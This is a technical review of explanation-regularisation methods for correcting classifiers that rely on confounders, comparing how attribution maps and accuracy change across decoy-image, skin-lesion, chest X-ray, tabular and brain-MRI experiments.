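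A researcher could settle the question by scoring a clean network on the same test images. Scoring an empty corner of each image would also help, since there is no square there for the network to respond to. A more direct test would be to change only the shade of the square and record how much the output changes.

### Results on images of clothing

Correction was harder on Decoy Fashion-MNIST. A network trained and tested without squares reached 98.7% accuracy on the training images and 89.1% on the test images.

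| Correction | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 34.8 | 57.6 | 99.5 | 58.3 |
| RRR | 0.0 | 24.2 | 27.4 | 98.7 | 89.4 |
| RRR-G | 2.1 | 4.6 | 38.1 | 90.2 | 78.6 |
| RBR | 6.0 | 16.0 | 34.9 | 96.6 | 87.6 |
| CDEP | 15.9 | 39.1 | 40.2 | 89.8 | 76.7 |
| HINT, simplified | 29.4 | 27.8 | 51.4 | 99.0 | 58.2 |
| Counterexamples | 8.1 | 24.4 | 31.1 | 99.1 | 87.7 |

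RRR again brought accuracy back to that of a clean network, but the Grad-CAM score fell by only 30%, less than half the reduction on Decoy MNIST. The network's design and the squares were the same, so the size of map transfer also depends on the images. Map transfer was also a poor measure of success here because, judged by test accuracy, the correction worked equally well on both datasets.

RRR-G had the opposite problem. The Grad-CAM score fell to 4.6% and the input-gradient score to 2.1%, so the correction appeared to have worked even when checked with a held-out explainer. But test accuracy was more than 10 percentage points below that of a clean network. The other two held-out explainers also gave worse results, with LIME highlighting 38.1% of the square and integrated gradients 28.8%, down from 38.9% before the correction. A flat region around each image would produce a low input-gradient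 score and a high integrated-gradient score, but Friedrich and colleagues did not test for one.

RRR-G seems to have mostly stopped the network from using the square but also made it worse at recognising clothes, which may explain more of the lost accuracy than any remaining reliance on the square. A network that still relied fully on the square would classify nearly all the training images correctly, but the network corrected with RRR-G had a training accuracy of only 90.2%. Its training accuracy exceeded its test accuracy by 11.6 points, compared with 9.6 for the clean network and 41.2 for the uncorrected one. CDEP shows a similar pattern, with a gap of 13.1 points.

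CDEP also raised the Grad-CAM score, from 34.8% to 39.1%, even though accuracy improved by 18.4 points. Someone using Grad-CAM as the outside check would have concluded that the correction made the network worse.

HINT failed to raise accuracy on these images above the level of the uncorrected network, but its Grad-CAM score improved from 34.8% to 27.8% (lower is better). On Decoy MNIST, accuracy had risen while this score got worse. Grad-CAM, the explainer HINT trains with, was therefore misleading both times.

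Friedrich and colleagues suggest that HINT failed on the clothing images because rewarding the right region was not enough to overcome the confounder. Tuning may also have contributed, because they set the weight of HINT's explanation loss to 0.1 for the clothing images and 1,000 for the digits. With masks covering only half of the relevant region, HINT gained 21 points on the same images, so its failure with complete masks may not be a basic limit of the method.

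LIME scores tracked test accuracy most closely in this experiment. Ranking the table's seven rows by LIME score gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, except that HINT and the uncorrected network, whose accuracies differ by 0.1 points, swap places. Input gradients would rank RRR-G second, ahead of RBR and counterexamples, and Grad-CAM would rank it first. The match between LIME scores and accuracy was weaker on Decoy MNIST, partly because five of the six corrections had LIME scores within 6 points of each other and accuracies within 2 points.

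Part of LIME's advantage may be that none of the explanation losses used it, so no correction could lower its score at the expense of accuracy. LIME also measures how the output changes when parts of the image are removed, which is closer to testing behaviour than taking a gradient is. Seven averages on one dataset are not enough to separate these reasons. They do suggest that LIME scores could be used to compare several corrections of the same network, even when a clean network's score is unknown.

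### Results on skin images

For ISIC19, Friedrich and colleagues used two test sets with the same malignant images. The benign images had no patches in one set and at least one patch each in the other. All scores and accuracies in the table are again percentages.

| Correction | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME | Accuracy without patches | Accuracy with patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 | 88.4 | 93.0 |
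| RRR | 16.6 | 27.4 | 58.9 | 88.1 | 94.2 |
| RRR-G | 11.9 | 0.9 | 34.7 | 88.4 | 92.3 |
| RBR | 17.2 | 28.5 | 58.0 | 80.3 | 94.5 |
| CDEP | 25.5 | 5.4 | 67.4 | 87.9 | 92.3 |
| HINT, simplified | 31.1 | 22.0 | 60.9 | 87.7 | 92.8 |
| Counterexamples | 32.7 | 36.6 | 61.5 | 87.5 | 92.6 |

RRR only halved the score for the explainer it was trained through, and the result varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 8.7 points). The LIME score fell by 7%. RRR-G transferred much better, lowering the score by 64% for input gradients and 45% for LIME. On the digits, RRR was better by almost every measure, so the best training explainer for a small network is not necessarily the best for a large one.

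CDEP lowered the Grad-CAM score from 35.2% to 5.4% but raised the LIME score from 63.6% to 67.4%. Counterexamples barely changed the three scores, though the one for Grad-CAM rose slightly. Across the typology's 54 comparisons between a corrected and an uncorrected network, the score rose in five, so its summary that the corrections reduced the wrong-reason scores "for all methods on all datasets" is too strong.

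No correction improved accuracy on the images without patches, and RBR lowered it by about 8 points. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the corrections were still useful, because they changed the explanations. This follows only if a better map is evidence of a better network, and the accuracy figures don't confirm that it is.

The accuracy figures do not show that the corrections failed, either. The Decoy MNIST test images contain misleading squares, but the main ISIC19 test set leaves out the images with patches. A network that treats a patch as a sign of a benign lesion has no patches to mislead it there, so correcting it may not change its accuracy at all. A stronger test would add patches to photographs of malignant lesions and count how many diagnoses change to benign.

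Friedrich and colleagues use the second test set to look for remaining reliance on the patches. Before any correction, accuracy was 4.6 points higher when the benign images had patches, which they take as a sign that the networks used the patches to some extent. If so, a successful correction should shrink the difference. It fell to 3.9 points with RRR-G but rose to 6.1 with RRR, although RRR had lowered all three wrong-reason scores. The test is not decisive, since benign lesions photographed with patches may be easier to classify for other reasons, but it provides no evidence that RRR reduced the network's reliance on the patches.

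The network may also have replaced one confounder with another. After the correction with RRR, Grad-CAM maps highlighted dark corners in some photographs, a possible confounder the researchers had not known about. They present this as a benefit of showing explanations, because a person could now mark the corners as well. However, a wrong-reason score for the patches can also improve while the network still uses something else irrelevant to the diagnosis. The researchers left ISIC19 out of their remaining experiments because of these possible additional confounders.

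### Correcting a network that has already learned the confounder

In practice, people usually discover a confounder after the network has finished training. Friedrich and colleagues tested this case by training a network without correction for 50 epochs and then switching on the explanation loss or adding the counterexamples.

RRR, RRR-G, HINT and counterexamples restored test accuracy. With RRR, accuracy first dropped and then rose sharply, because the new loss was suddenly very large. The researchers think better tuning would avoid the drop. RBR and CDEP did not recover the lost accuracy, and the researchers suspect RBR also needed more tuning. The experiment tracked accuracy during training but did not compare attribution maps, so it does not show whether map transfer is weaker when a network has to unlearn a confounder.

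When Friedrich and colleagues also varied the number of masks, RRR needed only a few dozen to overcome the square, while counterexamples needed considerably more. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) had earlier shown that a small share of masks can be enough. In its experiment, a square in all four corners of each digit image lowered test accuracy from 98.7% to 72.5%. After one epoch without feedback, the researchers trained the network for 17 more with masks for 189 of the 54,000 training images, which brought accuracy back to within 1.7 points of the original level.

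Friedrich and colleagues chose the weight of each explanation loss by test accuracy, so the tables for the digits and clothes show map transfer at only one weight for each method. A larger weight might improve the held-out maps further, or it might improve only the training explainer's map while reducing accuracy. Scores at several weights would distinguish between these possibilities.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have repeated this comparison on transformers or on a larger dataset. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) covers how to find and fix such faults, a broader subject than whether a correction changes the maps of held-out explainers. The only large network Friedrich and colleagues tested was VGG16, where RRR lowered the LIME score by 7%, compared with 46% in the small network on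 Decoy MNIST. The images and confounders also differed, so network size may not be the cause. Because the results differ so much between two convolutional networks, neither percentage is a reliable estimate for a transformer.

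## Correcting through several explainers at once, and training explainers to agree

Since a correction through one explainer leaves the maps of others partly uncorrected, an obvious remedy is to train through several at once. Friedrich and colleagues (2023) tested this by summing explanation losses. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) instead trained networks to make different explainers give similar scores. This method uses no human masks, which summing losses still requires, so it contains no information about which features are confounders.

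### Adding up the explanation losses

The combined objective gives each explainer its own loss and its own weight:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\, L_{\text{exp},i}$$

Friedrich and colleagues used the same small network as in their single-explainer experiments and again averaged results over five runs. The table gives wrong-reason scores and test accuracy, as percentages, on Decoy MNIST for nine of the combinations they tried.

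| Correction | Input gradients | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR + RRR-G | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 29.6 | 98.1 |
| RRR + RBR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.8 | 31.0 | 98.9 |
| RRR + RRR-G + RBR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 27.9 | 98.3 |
| RRR + CDEP | 0.0 | 0.2 | 18.5 | 29.2 | 98.5 |
| RRR-G + HINT | 1.0 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 30.1 | 94.6 |
| RRR + HINT | 0.0 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 27.4 | 94.4 |
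| CDEP + HINT | 0.3 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 31.0 | 97.4 |
| RRR + counterexamples | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 29.6 | 98.8 |
| HINT + counterexamples | 0.9 | 14.8 | 5.8 | 27.3 | 97.4 |

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that combining explainers improves the maps, including those of explainers that none of the losses use. The fairest comparison is with RRR alone, which reduced both gradient scores to zero and left scores of 13.3% for Grad-CAM and 32.1% for LIME. Adding the Grad-CAM penalty (RRR-G) cut the Grad-CAM score to 3.1%, but Grad-CAM was then used in training. Of the two explainers still held out, LIME improved by 2.5 points and integrated gradients got worse by 2.2.

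They also cite RRR + RBR as evidence that unrelated explainers benefit. Its Grad-CAM score was only 1.5 points lower than with RRR alone, less than the standard deviation of either result, and its LIME score was 1.1 points lower. The combination of all three penalties is better evidence, because it lowered the LIME score by 4.2 points, well beyond the variation between runs.

On the clothing images, adding the Grad-CAM penalty (RRR-G) to the input-gradient penalty (RRR) made the Grad-CAM maps cleaner, lowering their score from 24.2% to 2.7%. The LIME score barely changed, from 27.4% to 27.7%, and test accuracy fell from 89.4% to 86.9%. The combination was still much more accurate than RRR-G alone, which reached only 78.6%.

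### Whether the second explainer causes the improvement

Adding counterexamples to RRR lowered the LIME score to 29.6%, the same score as adding the Grad-CAM penalty. Counterexamples involve no explainer in training, so that improvement in LIME's maps does not require a second explainer.

RRR-G and HINT both use Grad-CAM, RRR-G as a penalty and HINT as a reward. Adding HINT to RRR-G lowered the score from 11.9% to 1.0% for input gradients and from 21.0% to 8.5% for integrated gradients, a result that Friedrich and colleagues highlight. This shows that a second kind of feedback can improve held-out maps without a second explainer. On the clothing images, however, adding HINT raised the input-gradient score from 2.1% to 5.2%.

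Although the maps on the digits improved, test accuracy fell to 94.6%, below that of either method alone. Training accuracy was only 93.2%, even though the squares in the training images reveal the digit, so the two losses together seem to have interfered with learning the task in general. RRR + HINT shows the same pattern, with 93.4% on the training images and 94.4% on the test images.

On the digits, the networks with the lowest LIME scores were not the most accurate. The three lowest scores, between 27.3% and 27.4%, came from combinations with HINT, and these networks were 94.4% to 97.4% accurate. RRR alone had a higher LIME score but was more accurate than all three.

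Adding a loss also strengthens the correction, because it adds a second penalty. Friedrich and colleagues do not compare the combinations with a single penalty at a higher weight, so part of the improvement could come from the stronger penalty rather than from the variety of explainers. Training with RRR at several weights and recording the LIME score each time would help separate these effects.

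### Choosing the weights and paying for the computation

Each additional explainer adds a weight to tune. Trying every combination of five values per weight takes 5 training runs with one explainer, 25 with two and 125 with three, without repeating any run with different random seeds. The best weights differ so widely between methods that a value that suits one loss is no guide to the value for another. It may not even suit the same loss when that loss is combined with others. The Grad-CAM score was 3.5% with all three penalties, compared with 1.5% for RRR-G alone. Friedrich and colleagues suggest investigating the weights further to balance the explainers.

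Poorly balanced weights may also explain some of the damage from HINT. Adding it to RBR lowered accuracy on the digits from 99.1% to 95.4%, but adding it to RRR on the clothing images left accuracy at 89.4%. The typology had used a far larger weight for HINT on the digits than on the clothing images. If the 2023 experiments did the same, the reward may have been too strong on the digits.

Friedrich and colleagues warn about the extra computation but give no times for the combinations. If each loss adds as much time as it does alone, the typology's timings imply roughly 690 seconds for RRR + RRR-G and 1,600 for all three penalties, compared with 96 for ordinary training. Sharing the input gradients between RRR and RBR would save some of this time.

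### Strengthening a single explainer instead

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep input gradients as the only training explainer but penalise them over a whole neighbourhood of each example. They argue that the gradient at a single point is a poor training signal, because a tiny change to the input can alter it drastically. Their method, R4, finds the largest gradient that any change $\xi$ to the masked features can produce, up to a size $\epsilon$:

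$$L_{\text{exp}} = \max_{\lVert \xi\rVert \le \epsilon} \bigl\lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m\odot\xi)\bigr\rVert$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for irrelevant features, and $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. This penalty can work on the earlier function $f(x) = 1 - v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ even at the flat point $x = 2$. With $\epsilon = 1.5$, the neighbourhood extends down to $x = 0.5$, where the gradient is $v$, so training can reduce $v$. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the whole neighbourhood is flat and the penalty still fails.

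If the masked gradient is at most $\delta$ throughout the neighbourhood, changing the masked features by $\epsilon$ or less changes the output by at most $\delta\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is large enough to include removing the grey square, the penalty also limits the effect that occlusion can measure there. This gives a reason to expect map transfer, whereas summing losses at single points does not.

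Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for ordinary networks. Ghitu and colleagues approximate it by trying random changes, by searching for the worst change, or by computing an upper bound. They report 20% fewer test errors than the best earlier methods and found that masks on 20% of the training examples were enough. These results measure accuracy, so they support behavioural transfer more directly than map transfer.

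Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, come closest to repeating the decoy-image comparison on a transformer. They placed small images of clothing on photographic backgrounds, then added a coloured square, matched the background to the class, or tinted the whole image. They trained a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a vision transformer with four additional losses, separately and together. Two act on input-gradient maps, and the other two use altered images, one showing only the clothing and the other hiding it.

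Using the four losses together improved accuracy in some of the tests with coloured squares, but did not consistently match the best single loss. It often caused comparatively large drops in accuracy on images where the confounder still matched the label. Some drop is expected on these images, because a network that ignores the confounder loses a useful clue. Dembinsky and colleagues suspect that the losses interfere with one another. They had chosen each loss's weight separately, so tuning the four weights together might have given better results.

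They also checked the maps of six explainers. The improvements from training on input gradients also appeared in SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, but were weaker and less consistent in occlusion, LIME and SHAP. The transformer showed the same overall pattern. In language models, too, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) found that improvements were largely limited to the attribution method used for training. These results support training with several different types of explainer to correct all their maps, but the weak results for the combined loss suggest that adding more terms can have drawbacks.

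### Training a network so that its explainers agree

Schwarzschild and colleagues call their method PEAR (post hoc explainer agreement regularisation). For explainers $E_1$ and $E_2$, training minimises

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}} - \lambda\bigl[\mu\, s(E_1, E_2) + (1-\mu)\, p(E_1, E_2)\bigr]$$

where $p$ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the scores and $s$ is the correlation of their ranks. The paper prints the correlations with a plus sign, but minimising that version would push the explainers apart.

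The two correlations detect different kinds of disagreement. Scores of (10, 0.2, 0.1) and (10, 0.1, 0.2) have an ordinary correlation of almost 1 but a rank correlation of 0.5. Conversely, the ranks ignore signs, so two explanations can rank the features identically while disagreeing about which ones count against the prediction. After a coarse search, Schwarzschild and colleagues mostly used $\mu = 0.75$, which gives more weight to the rank correlation. Since ranking is not differentiable, they replaced it with a smooth approximation.

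They trained for agreement between input gradients and integrated gradients, which are both differentiable. They describe integrated gradients as the average gradient along the path from the baseline to the input, and their results suggest that they left out the usual multiplication by the input's distance from the baseline. Before consensus training, the two explainers already ranked 87% of feature pairs in the same order on one dataset, although the 2022 practitioner study found strong disagreement between them on tabular data. Without the multiplication, the two give identical scores for any linear model, so the loss probably pushes a network toward linearity.

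The experiments used three tabular datasets, each with two classes and six or seven features: Bank Marketing, California Housing and Electricity. The networks had three hidden layers of 100 units. On California Housing, with $\lambda = 0.5$, pairwise rank agreement between the two training explainers rose from 87% to 96% on test data. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which appeared in the loss, rose from 56% to 79%, where chance is 50%. Agreement between LIME and SHAP also rose with $\lambda$ on all three datasets.

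This effect is broader than that of most single-explainer corrections on held-out maps. It is also a different kind of effect, because a correction has to lower the score of a particular region, whereas consensus training succeeds whenever the explainers rank the features similarly, regardless of which features rank highest.

### Accuracy, linearity and random features

Agreement cost some accuracy. The table shows test accuracy in percent at $\mu = 0.75$, with a logistic regression as the linear model.

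| Dataset | Linear model | Network, no consensus loss | $\lambda = 0.25$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| California Housing | 81.5 | 84.9 | 83.6 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| Electricity | 73.3 | 81.3 | 80.5 | 80.1 | 79.0 |

Schwarzschild and colleagues consider the drop in accuracy acceptable as long as the network still beats the linear model, which needs no separate explainer. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the network kept almost all of its accuracy advantage over the linear model on Bank Marketing, but lost about 15% of it on Electricity and about half on California Housing. With only the ordinary correlation in the loss ($\mu = 0$), accuracy on California Housing fell to 80.3%, below the linear model's.

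They then tested whether the networks had simply become more linear. They took flat slices through the input space, each defined by three data points, and fitted a linear model to the network's output on each slice. As $\lambda$ increased, the fitting error fell and the output's contour lines grew straighter. As a control, they trained networks without the consensus loss but with stronger weight decay, which keeps the weights small. The fitting error fell by a similar amount, but agreement barely improved, so they concluded that linearity alone is not enough to make the explainers agree.

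The control is weaker than it looks because the error scales with the output. Halving every output would halve the error without making the model any more linear, and would leave all the correlations between explainers unchanged. Weight decay may have done little more than shrink the outputs. Dividing the error by the spread of the outputs would give a fairer comparison. The conclusion could still be right, since input gradients and gradient times input can rank the features differently even in an exactly linear model.

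The explainers might also agree on meaningless scores. To test this, the researchers doubled the number of features by adding random ones and counted how often a random feature appeared in the top five. With the consensus loss, this fell from 11.8% to 9.1% of cases for LIME on Electricity, and from 43.1% to 0.1% for SmoothGrad on Bank Marketing. It rose from 8.7% to 20.4% for SHAP on California Housing, but random rankings would include such a feature more than 98% of the time. The explanations evidently kept useful information. The test provides little evidence about confounders, though, because they can predict the label, unlike random features.

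### Whether agreement is evidence of correctness

Schwarzschild and colleagues call consensus between explainers a sanity check, and do not claim that it makes a network easier to interpret. Their reason is that when explainers agree, it matters less which one a practitioner uses. Agreement would help the data scientists who have no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations, and a loan applicant would no longer receive a different reason depending on the software.

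However, explainers can agree perfectly on the wrong feature. If a network's output were a multiple of the grey square's brightness, input gradients and integrated gradients would both assign the whole score to the square, and the consensus loss would already be at its minimum.

Consensus training could even encourage a network to rely on a confounder. Suppose the correct rule is $x_1^3 + x_2$, and a confounder $z$ always equals half of that value in the training data. A network that computes $2z$ then makes the same training predictions as one that uses the correct rule. When all three features equal 1, the correct rule has a gradient of (3, 1, 0) and an average gradient from zero of (1, 1, 0), with a correlation of 0.76. The confounded network has (0, 0, 2) for both, with a correlation of 1. The two networks have the same task loss, but the confounded one has a lower consensus loss at this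 point. This is a realistic concern because confounders are often simpler than the features that should matter. However, the experiments with PEAR did not include a known confounder.

*AGRI-Fidelity* (Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection about detecting disease from recordings of poultry. A constant hum from the ventilation can predict the label, and several models or explainers may then highlight it. The paper compares explanations of four different models and tests whether their agreement exceeds chance by shifting each explanation map by a random amount in time and measuring how much agreement remains. If all four maps highlight a hum throughout the recording, shifting them changes nothing, so the method discounts the agreement. If they all highlight the same brief cough, the shifts destroy the overlap, so their agreement was unlikely to be a coincidence.

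They also require that removing the highlighted sound lowers the model's confidence. The method suits confounders that are constant in time, but a brief click from the recording equipment could pass both tests, and so could a grey square in an image version of the test.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, warn against using agreement to judge whether explainers correctly identify the features a network relies on, rightly or wrongly. They compared LIME, integrated gradients and three other explainers on five text datasets. The average Kendall's τ was 0.43 for an LSTM and only 0.11 for DistilBERT. They argue that the low agreement on DistilBERT does not mean that at most one of the explainers is any good, because each ranking may capture a narrow part of a network's behaviour and many rankings may be equally faithful. Without a known correct ranking, they argue,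 a correlation shows only how similar two rankings are.

Rank correlation can be low even when explainers largely agree on which features matter. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) gives an example from sentiment analysis in which the explainers highlight roughly the same words but have an average τ of 0.01. The order of the unimportant words dominates the result, as it does with pixels, so a consensus loss based on ranks would be a poor fit for long texts or images. This matters less for a table with six or seven columns.

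*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), which tests whether attribution methods can identify unimportant neurons in language models, provides evidence on the other side. Removing neurons that two methods both ranked near the bottom did much less damage to a LLaMA model than removing those with the lowest average ranking. The model's perplexity, which rises as its predictions of text get worse, was 10.7 when both methods had to agree and 66.1 when their rankings were averaged. On a Qwen model, though, requiring the same strict agreement made the methods far worse at finding the most important neurons. Selecting neurons that only one method ranked highly beat the averaged ranking on both tests and both models, so the disagreements also contained useful information.

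Agreement between explainers is some evidence of what a network relies on, especially when the methods work in different ways. It is much weaker evidence once the network is trained to produce it, because the explainers would then agree whether or not their shared ranking was faithful. Agreement between explainers not included in the loss, such as SmoothGrad and LIME, is more informative, but the same training also raised it.

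Selecting explanations for their similarity has a related drawback. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024) points out that nobody had tested PEAR's explanations with users, and suggests measuring how similar explanations are and showing them together only when they match. This would spare users some confusion, but it could also hide a confounder, because software that left out a mismatched explanation might remove the only one that revealed the fault. On the joined table of flower and cancer data, input gradients were the explanation that revealed it.

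## Whether a corrected map means a corrected network: the medical-image experiments

Training explainers to agree can make their maps consistent without making them right. Another check is to compare a map with a mask an expert has drawn on the image. Earlier studies in medical imaging had taken maps that highlight the wrong anatomy as a sign that a network would fail on patients from elsewhere. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021) started from the same assumption in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* but came to doubt it. They used masks to correct networks, then measured how well the maps matched the masks and how well the networks classified images in which a confounder pointed to the wrong answer.

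### The measurements and the corrections

The experiments measured behaviour by AUC, the chance that a network gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A network that relies entirely on a confounder has an AUC of 0 once its correlation with the disease is reversed.

They checked the maps with input gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion. From each map they kept the highest-scoring pixels, as many as the mask contains, and computed the overlap between this set $A$ and the mask $B$:

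$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If the map and the mask each cover 100 pixels and share 50, their overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. A random map would also score about 0.33 with a mask that covers half the image, but only 0.05 with one that covers a tenth, so scores from tasks with masks of different sizes are not comparable. The masks in these experiments mark the relevant region, and the corrections act on everything outside it.

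All the networks were versions of ResNet-18, and each result averages ten training runs. Two of the corrections, RRR and GradMask, penalise gradients outside the mask. RRR is the input-gradient penalty from 2017, while GradMask uses the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. Unlike RRR's penalty, GradMask's penalty does not vanish when a two-class network gives both classes equal probability.

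ActDiff (activation difference) involves no explainer. It shuffles the pixels outside the mask to make a copy $\tilde x$ of each image, then penalises the distance between the activations $o$ that the original and the copy produce in a late layer:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\bigl\lVert o(\tilde x) - o(x)\bigr\rVert_2$$

An adversarial loss has the same goal but uses a second network, which is trained to distinguish the two sets of activations while the first is trained to make them indistinguishable. As a control, Viviano and colleagues trained ordinary networks only on the shuffled copies and tested them on intact images.

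### Counting crosses

In the synthetic task, each image contains one or two crosses, and the network has to tell how many. Every training image has a small box in the bottom right corner if there are two crosses, or in the bottom left if there is one. In the validation and test images, the box is in the opposite corner.

The uncorrected network learned to use the box and scored an AUC of about 0 on the validation images. ActDiff and the adversarial loss taught the network to count crosses, although the adversarial loss took longer. The two gradient penalties also stopped the network from depending on the box, but training with them was unstable and never reached the best performance. All four corrections moved the integrated-gradient maps away from the box. Across the training runs, higher overlap was associated with higher AUC.

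The control was an exception even here. It classified the test images well, but its maps still highlighted the box. None of its training images contained an intact box, so it could not have learned what the box predicted.

### X-rays from two collections

The first medical task was to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays from two collections, PadChest and NIH. Of the patients with the condition, 90% came from PadChest in the training data and 90% came from NIH in the test data. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, because earlier work had found networks attributing importance to the patient's shoulder. The last row of the table shows results for an uncorrected network trained and tested on data in which the source of the image did not predict the disease.

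| Training | AUC | Overlap, input gradients | Overlap, integrated gradients | Overlap, occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Adversarial loss | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| No confounder, no correction | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

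GradMask's correction carried over to other explainers, raising the overlap by 0.17 for integrated gradients and 0.09 for occlusion. ActDiff raised all three overlaps by more than 0.2 without using an explainer. These results are good evidence that corrections carry over between explainers' maps on real images.

The networks' behaviour changed much less than their maps. AUC rose by only 0.03 with ActDiff and 0.04 with GradMask, about as much as it varied between runs. Both networks had better maps than the network trained without the confounder, but their AUC was about 0.2 lower, so anyone judging by the maps alone would have chosen the worse networks. Among the networks trained with the confounder, the control had the highest AUC, though its maps had barely improved.

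GradMask also improved the maps when there was no confounder to correct. The input-gradient overlap rose from 0.48 to 0.55, and AUC from 0.93 to 0.94.

RRR's poor result is weak evidence about gradient penalties in general. The automatic tuning set the penalty's weight to 0.0001, the lowest value allowed, so the penalty was almost switched off. The same happened in the second medical task.

### X-rays taken from two directions

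The second task was to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays taken either from front to back or from back to front. In the training data, 90% of the pneumonia images were taken from one direction, and in the test data most were taken from the other. The masks were boxes drawn around the signs of pneumonia.

| Training | AUC | Overlap, input gradients | Overlap, integrated gradients | Overlap, occlusion |
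|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial loss | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| No confounder, no correction | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

ActDiff recovered most of the lost AUC, but its maps got worse under all three explainers. The GradMask network had the best input-gradient maps of the confounded networks, as good as those of the network trained without the confounder, yet it detected pneumonia no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.49. That is still a large improvement on 0.20, so GradMask probably reduced the network's reliance on the view. Its occlusion maps did not improve, with overlap staying at 0.08.

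The network's behaviour improved even though its maps did not, but it is less clear that the ActDiff loss caused the improvement. In a follow-up, Viviano and colleagues included much smaller weights in the tuning range. The selected weight for the pneumonia task was about 10⁻¹², and AUC was 0.71, slightly higher than before. They suspect that the loss is powerful even at tiny weights because the boxes are small. But a weight of one trillionth leaves almost nothing of the loss, so the gain may come from another difference from ordinary training. For example, the learning rate was several hundred times lower, and the shuffled copies also passed through the network's normalisation layers.

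### Why the two measures came apart

A mask can only exclude a confounder that occupies a particular part of the image. The direction of an X-ray changes how the lungs, shoulders and torso look, so a network can recognise the view from pixels inside the mask. A collection of images can also have a characteristic contrast or sharpness that affects every pixel. A network that relied on either cue within the lungs would have an excellent overlap score but would still fail when the confounder became associated with the other class. In the crosses task, by contrast, the box was always outside the mask.

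The opposite error is possible too. Viviano and colleagues point out that a convolutional filter learned from the relevant region also responds to similar patterns elsewhere. A map can therefore highlight pixels outside the mask even if the network learned nothing from them.

Viviano and colleagues found no relationship between better maps and better generalisation in the real data, and they now doubt that maps can show whether a network has overfitted. In their tables, however, the uncorrected network trained without a confounder had a higher overlap than the one trained with it, in both medical tasks and under all three explainers. This comparison is weak because the test images also differed, but it suggests that a poor overlap can be a useful warning before anyone corrects the network. Overlap becomes less informative once training has discouraged the network from using the region outside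 the mask. Viviano and colleagues also caution that they used small samples and large shifts between training and test data.

Even the modest gains depended on suitable validation data. The main experiments tuned each correction on images in which the confounder's association with the label was reversed. When the validation images had the same bias as the training images, and the loss weights were fixed at 1, most networks had a validation AUC above 0.9, but none of them exceeded 0.43 on the pneumonia test images. GradMask still helped on the heart images, with a test AUC of 0.74 compared with 0.64 for the uncorrected network.

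### Better-placed maps of brain tumours

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (October 2026), Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues separate the location of a map from its faithfulness. They trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, and compared ordinary training with a method that makes Grad-CAM maps consistent when the image changes. If the program flips a scan, for example, the map should flip with it.

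Let $g(x)$ be the Grad-CAM map of image $x$ and $T_i$ a random crop and flip. The loss for image $i$ is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp\bigl(\mathrm{sim}(T_i g(x_i),\, g(T_i x_i))/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_j \exp\bigl(\mathrm{sim}(T_i g(x_i),\, g(T_j x_j))/\tau\bigr)}$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is small when the transformed map resembles the map of the transformed image more than it resembles the maps of other images. It uses no human masks, so a network that consistently highlighted the same irrelevant part of a scan could also satisfy it.

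Akter and colleagues used radiologists' outlines of the tumours only for evaluation. The pointing-game score, the share of images in which the map's highest value lies inside the tumour, rose from 27.24% to 36.02%. The share of the map's total score that fell inside the tumour rose from 11.17% to 18.01%. Accuracy went from 93.63% to 94.87%, which they do not treat as an improvement.

They then tested whether the highlighted areas mattered more to the network:

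| Test | What the program does | Better result | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removes pixels, highest scores first | Lower | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Insertion | Restores pixels, highest scores first | Higher | 0.73 | 0.78 |
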